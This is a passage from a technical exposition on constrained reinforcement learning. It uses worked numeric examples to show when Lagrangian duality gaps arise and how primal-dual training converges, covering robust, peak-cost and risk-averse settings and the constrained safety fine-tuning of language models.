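In the three-job example, the optimal Lagrange multiplier is 1.2, the slope of $V$ at a budget of 10. Subtracting 1.2 times each job's cost from its reward gives $27 - 1.2 \times 18 = 5.4$ for job 1, $18 - 1.2 \times 15 = 0$ for job 2 and $15 - 1.2 \times 15 = -3$ for job 3. The Bellman equation therefore requires the agent to accept job 1 and decline job 3, but allows any probability of accepting job 2. Complementary slackness requires the agent to use exactly 10 units of cost, so it must accept job 2 with probability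 0.8. The bound is $5.4/3 + 1.2 \times 10 = 13.8$, which equals $V(10)$.

### A correct value without a correct policy

In the one-state example, the Bellman equation does not determine the policy. At $\lambda = 1$ the net reward of going fast is $1 - 1 = 0$, the same as for going slow, so the equation reduces to $v = 0.9\,v$ and every policy satisfies condition 5. Safety rules out always going fast, which costs twice the budget, and complementary slackness rules out always going slow, which returns nothing. Together they leave only the policies whose expected cost is exactly 5. At any other value of $\lambda$, the best policy is either always going fast or always going slow.

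Ding and colleagues warn against treating a constrained problem as an ordinary MDP with a fixed Lagrange multiplier, even the optimal one, a mistake already known as the "scalarization fallacy". Standard MDP solvers make it worse because they usually return a deterministic policy. If every optimal safe policy has to randomise, such a solver can't return one for any multiplier. Paternain and colleagues are therefore right that constrained problems can be solved exactly in terms of multipliers as far as the value is concerned, but recovering a policy takes a further step.

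The price also carries the dependence on the starting distribution that broke the ordinary Bellman equation. Take the earlier problem with states L and R and $\gamma = \tfrac14$, in which the expected safety score must be at least 0. Since a higher score is better here, the agent receives $\lambda$ per unit of score. At $\lambda = 2$, each step in R is worth $1 + 2 = 3$, so $v(R) = 3/(1-\tfrac14) = 4$. Moving from L to R is worth $1 - 2 + \tfrac14 \times 4 = 0$, the same as staying. If the agent starts in L with probability $\rho$, the bound is

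$$D(2) = 4\,(1 - \rho).$$

This equals the optimal safe value for every $\rho$ from $\tfrac23$ to 1, including the values 0.89, 0.40 and 0 in the earlier table. The same equation works for all these starts, although the best probability of staying in L ranges from 0 to 1 across them.

Haviv's example is more delicate. The long-run version of the conditions uses a single constant for the average net reward in all the states that the agent can reach. Measured against the limit of 0.125, the net average is $-0.075\lambda$ in chain 1 and $10 + 0.075\lambda$ in chain 2, if the agent spends exactly 5% of its time in bad states there. These are equal only at $\lambda \approx -67$, which is why no valid multiplier exists. If the equation may have a different constant in each chain, a price of 200 works. Choosing $b$ instead of $a$ then earns \$10 more but adds 5 percentage points of time in bad states,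 which costs $200 \times 0.05 = \$10$. The bound is

$$\tfrac12(0 - 200 \times 0.2) + \tfrac12(10 - 200 \times 0.05) + 200 \times 0.125 = 5,$$

the optimal safe value from $x$ in dollars. An agent that starts at $y$ faces a price of 0, because the limit doesn't bind there, and it chooses $b$.

### Oscillation in primal-dual training

Learning algorithms have to find the price and the policy together. A primal-dual method alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

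$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big\}.$$

The Lagrange multiplier increases when the policy exceeds the constraint limit and decreases when the policy is below it. If the policy is optimal for the current multiplier, this update is a step of subgradient descent on the dual function $D$, so with small steps the multiplier approaches an optimal value, though the policy may not converge.

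Suppose that the step size is $\eta = 0.02$ and the multiplier starts at 0.95 in the one-state example. The best policy is to always go fast. Its cost of 10 is 5 over the budget, so the multiplier rises by $0.02 \times 5 = 0.1$ to 1.05. Now the best policy is to always go slow. Its cost of 0 is 5 under the budget, so the multiplier falls back to 0.95 and the cycle repeats. A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 1, but the policy still switches between always going fast and always going slow.

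Changing the policy gradually doesn't fix this. Suppose the agent goes fast with probability $p$, and $p$ changes in proportion to the slope of the Lagrangian, $10(1-\lambda)$. With very small steps, $p$ and $\lambda$ circle the solution $(\tfrac12, 1)$ without getting closer to it. With larger steps, they spiral outwards.

The average over a full cycle is still optimal, because it is equivalent to the earlier policy that tosses one fair coin at the start. Many convergence theorems for primal-dual methods are about this kind of average or mixture. Ding and colleagues object that individual policies can violate the constraint by a large margin even when their average is good. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, add that a mixture requires storing every policy from training, and that it satisfies the constraint only on average over the random choice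 of policy.

### Methods whose last policy converges

A bonus for randomness removes the ties that cause the jumps. If the agent receives $\tau$ times the entropy of its action probabilities at each step, its best policy in the one-state example is to go fast with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1-\lambda)/\tau}}.$$

This policy is unique for every value of the Lagrange multiplier. With $\tau = 0.1$, it goes fast with probability 0.62 at a multiplier of 0.95, 0.5 at 1 and 0.38 at 1.05. A small error in the multiplier now causes only a small error in the policy, and the same multiplier updates with $\eta = 0.02$ converge. In most problems the bonus also distorts the solution slightly, so higher accuracy requires a smaller $\tau$.

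Ding and colleagues propose two methods that update the policy and the Lagrange multiplier at the same time. Their regularised method, RPG-PD, adds an entropy bonus for the policy and a quadratic term for the multiplier. Their optimistic method, OPG-PD, makes a provisional update, then uses the gradient at that point for the real update, which damps the oscillation without either extra term. In their experiment, a standard primal-dual method oscillated and its final policy violated the constraint, while the final policies of both new methods satisfied it. The optimistic method reached the highest return, and the regularised method's return was slightly lower because of its extra terms.

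Lu and colleagues start from dual descent, which solves the entropy-regularised MDP almost exactly before each update of the multiplier. Because the best policy for each multiplier is unique, $D$ is differentiable, and its slope is the unused budget. They then show that one policy update per multiplier update can be enough. The multiplier changes little between updates, so the previous policy is already close to the best one for the new multiplier, and the error from each incomplete solution fades instead of accumulating.

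All the methods assume the Slater condition. To bring both the shortfall in return and the constraint violation below a multiple of $\varepsilon$, the number of policy updates grows as follows, leaving out logarithmic factors for the powers of $1/\varepsilon$:

| Method | Updates needed | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | Every action keeps a small minimum probability |
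| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ | All optimal policies visit states equally often; every state is a possible start |
| Lu and colleagues, dual descent | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | An accurate solution at each price |
| Lu and colleagues, one update per price | $1/\varepsilon^5$ | None |
| Lu and colleagues, one update with a warm start | $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ | A nearly optimal policy for the first price |

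Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore multiplies the work by about 64 for the regularised method, 32 for one policy update per Lagrange multiplier, 11 for one update with a warm start, and 4 for dual descent. With a warm start and $K$ policy updates per multiplier, the exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ is $2 + 3/2^K$, so three updates reduce it to about 2.4.

The logarithmic rate looks far better than the others, but its constants depend on the problem, and Lu and colleagues point out that they may be unbounded. The requirement that every state be a possible start is also hard to meet for a robot that always starts from its charging station. Ding and colleagues say that the regularised method doesn't need this requirement, while Lu and colleagues list the method among those that do.

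The rates in the table also assume that the agent can evaluate each policy exactly. The final policy may exceed the budget by a small amount, but Ding and colleagues show that training with a slightly tighter limit can remove the violation.

### Where the gap opens

If a problem satisfies the Slater condition, the best Lagrangian bound at budget $d$ is the height at $d$ of the lowest concave curve that lies on or above $V$. When $V$ is concave, the bound equals $V$. When $V$ has a jump or a dip, the bound exceeds $V$ at some budgets near it.

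Whether $V$ is concave depends on the class of policies. Suppose the return and cost are both expected values over trajectories, and the agent may toss a coin at the start to choose between two policies. The toss averages both their returns and their costs, so $V$ is concave. A class that doesn't allow this toss may have a duality gap.

Stationary deterministic policies are the simplest example. In the one-state problem with a budget of 5, the only safe one always goes slow and returns 0. The Lagrangian bound is still 5, because for each value of the Lagrange multiplier one of the two deterministic policies is optimal among all policies, so the gap is 5. In the three-job example with a budget of 10, the best deterministic policy returns 11 and the bound is 13.8, a gap of 2.8. With a budget of 11, accepting jobs 1 and 2 uses the whole budget and returns 15, which equals the bound.

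For any finite discounted problem, restricting the agent to stationary deterministic policies leaves the bound unchanged, since an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy of this kind. The gap is exactly the return the agent loses through the restriction. A larger policy class can close it, but better training with better Lagrange multipliers can't. In the one-state example, the fixed timetable of fast and slow steps is deterministic but not stationary, and it returns 5.

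### Uncertain models

There can be a duality gap even when stationary policies are allowed to randomise. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows this for robust problems, in which the transition probabilities are known only to lie in some range. A policy's return and safety score are each defined as the worst value over that range.

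The example has two states. The agent starts in state 0, where each step earns a reward of 1. Each step in state 1 earns a safety score of 1. In state 0 the agent can either stay, which always succeeds, or try to leave, which fails with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. From state 1 it always returns to state 0. The discount factor is 0.5.

The worst case for the reward is that leaving usually succeeds, and the worst case for the safety score is that it usually fails. If a stationary policy has a worst-case safety score of $u$, its worst-case return works out as

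$$\frac{2-u}{1+u}, \qquad 0 \le u \le \tfrac29.$$

This curve is convex, so it lies below the straight line between its endpoints. For a required score of 0.1, the best stationary policy tries to leave with probability $\tfrac{8}{19}$ and has a return of $\tfrac{19}{11} \approx 1.727$. The best Lagrangian bound is on the straight line, at about 1.755. If the failure probability were known, the return would be the straight line $2-u$ and the gap would vanish.

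The gap here is under 2% of the value. The paper's illustration requires a score of 1, which no policy can achieve, but its formulas also give a gap at attainable levels such as 0.1. The gap closes if the agent chooses at random, once at the start, between trying to leave at every opportunity (with probability 0.45) and never trying. This agent has a worst-case score of 0.1 and a worst-case return of about 1.755. Ma and colleagues note that earlier work had proved strong duality, meaning a gap of zero, for robust problems over a different space of policies.

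They also caution that a duality gap doesn't rule out the convergence of primal-dual methods, though it removes the usual reason to expect it. Their own algorithm uses no Lagrange multipliers. When the policy violates a constraint, the algorithm updates it to reduce the violation, and otherwise updates it to increase the return. After $T$ iterations, the expected shortfall in return is of order $1/\sqrt T$ plus a term proportional to the size of the uncertainty set. Further training doesn't reduce this second term.

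### Peak costs

The gap can be much larger when the constraint is on the peak (highest) cost along a trajectory. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that satisfies the Slater condition. At each step an agent can stop, for a reward of 4 and no cost, or continue, for a reward of 8 and a cost of $\tfrac12$. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expected peak cost must be at most 0.4.

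The peak cost is $\tfrac12$ if the agent ever continues and 0 if it stops at once. A stationary policy that stops with probability $p$ at each step therefore has

$$\text{expected peak cost} = \frac{1-p}{2}, \qquad \text{return} = \frac{8-4p}{0.1+0.9p}.$$

The policy is safe if $p \ge 0.2$, and the best safe choice, $p = 0.2$, returns $\tfrac{180}{7} \approx 25.7$. Always stopping has a peak cost of 0, which is strictly below the safety limit.

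For any multiplier $\lambda$, the Lagrangian is highest at either $p = 0$ or $p = 1$, where it equals $80 - 0.1\lambda$ and $4 + 0.4\lambda$ respectively. The larger of these is the bound. It is smallest at $\lambda = 152$, where both equal 64.8, about two and a half times the stationary value.

The stationary agent does badly because it stops with probability 0.2 at every step, even after it has continued once and could continue forever without raising the peak cost further. An agent with memory can decide once, at the start, to continue forever with probability 0.8 and otherwise stop immediately. Its expected peak cost is 0.4 and its return is $0.8 \times 80 + 0.2 \times 4 = 64.8$, so it attains the bound. The gap between the bound and the stationary agent's return is therefore the value of remembering the first choice.

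Mukhopadhyay and colleagues replace the Lagrangian with the larger of two quantities: the loss of reward divided by a scaling factor, and the amount by which the peak cost exceeds its limit. If the scaling factor is at least $1/((1-\gamma)\varepsilon)$, an exact solution earns at least as much reward as the best safe policy and exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the factor must be at least 1,000. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, this method kept the peak cost within its limit and earned more reward than a primal-dual method. The duality gap may not explain that result, because Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe their primal-dual baseline as designed to constrain cumulative cost rather than peak cost.

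### Risk-averse objectives

For one family of risk measures, duality returns once the agent fixes an extra number. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, study measures such as the average over the worst 10% of steps, weighting each step by its discount. For costs and a worst fraction $\beta$, this average is

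$$\min_t \Big\{ t + \frac1\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(c - t,\, 0)\big] \Big\},$$

where the expectation is over the normalised occupancy measure. For a fixed threshold $t$, the expression in braces is an ordinary expected cost with a modified cost function. The earlier proof then applies, so there is no gap at that $t$ if the Slater condition holds there.

Suppose that in the one-state example the worst half of the steps must cost at most 0.6 on average. If the agent goes fast with probability $p \le \tfrac12$, this average is $2p$, so the best safe policy has $p = 0.3$ and returns 3. The best threshold is $t = 0$, which doubles the cost of a fast step. The total budget is $0.6 \times 10 = 6$, so the Lagrangian bound is $10\max(1-2\lambda,0) + 6\lambda$, which reaches its minimum of 3 at $\lambda = \tfrac12$. At $t = 1$, every step has a modified cost of 1, so no policy is safe.

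The agent still has to search over $t$. Lee and colleagues prove that the whole procedure is exact if the Slater condition holds at every threshold in some compact, convex set that contains the best threshold and at least one other point. In the one-state example, the interval from 0 to 0.5 is such a set, because always going slow has a modified cost of $t$, which stays below 0.6. The result covers risk measured over steps. For risk measures applied to the total return of a trajectory, Lee and colleagues report that earlier work had not established such an exact relation between the Lagrangian and the original problem.

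### Neural networks and language models

Neural networks form another class that may not allow mixing, since there may be no setting of the weights that reproduces the average of two policies. The gap is small if the network can approximate every policy well. Paternain and colleagues call a family of policies $\varepsilon$-universal if, for every policy, the family has a member whose action probabilities in each state differ from that policy's by at most $\varepsilon$ in total. They prove that the normalised occupancy measures of the two policies then differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Discounting therefore limits how much the errors at successive steps can add up, but the bound grows as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is 0.1 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

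*Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gap for fine-tuning a language model. For example, the model should give helpful answers while keeping its average safety score at least a set amount above a reference model's. The objective includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the reference model's distribution over answers. Each answer counts as a single decision, so there is no sequence of states.

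Over all possible distributions of answers, the problem is convex and has no gap under the Slater condition. The penalty also makes the best distribution unique at each price. With one constraint, it is

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{(r(x,y) + \lambda h(x,y))/\beta},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $h$ the safety score minus its required level. In contrast to the one-state example, the optimal price therefore determines the optimal policy as well as its value.

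An actual model can represent only some distributions. Let $\nu$ be the largest error in approximating any distribution, measured both in the probabilities and in the penalty term, and let $M$ bound the sizes of $r$ and $h$. If some setting of the weights satisfies the constraints with enough room to spare, Zhang and colleagues prove that the duality gap is at most

$$(M + \beta + M\lambda)\,\nu,$$

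where $\lambda$ is the optimal price for a slightly stricter constraint (or the sum of the prices, if there are several constraints). With $M = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 2$ and $\nu = 0.01$, this is 0.031. A demanding constraint has a high price, so it also has a looser guarantee. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains language models to turn questions into database queries, has a similar theorem in which the gap vanishes if the model can represent every policy.

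Zhang and colleagues argue that $\nu$ is small because large models can approximate a very wide range of distributions, but the assumption is demanding because it covers every prompt and every possible way of answering it. The Lagrange multiplier is also harder to determine than the value. Under a further condition on the curvature of $D$, the multiplier computed with the actual model differs from the ideal one by an amount of order $\sqrt\nu$. If $\nu$ falls by a factor of 100, the bound on the gap falls by a factor of about 100, but the bound on the multiplier's error falls by a factor of only about 10.

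The algorithm retrains the model at a series of Lagrange multipliers, lowering the multiplier when the model satisfies the constraint with room to spare and raising it otherwise. An earlier method computes the optimal multiplier for unrestricted distributions and trains the model once with it. In tests on two public datasets of human preferences about helpfulness and safety, repeated training satisfied the constraints much more closely and gave a better trade-off between the two goals.
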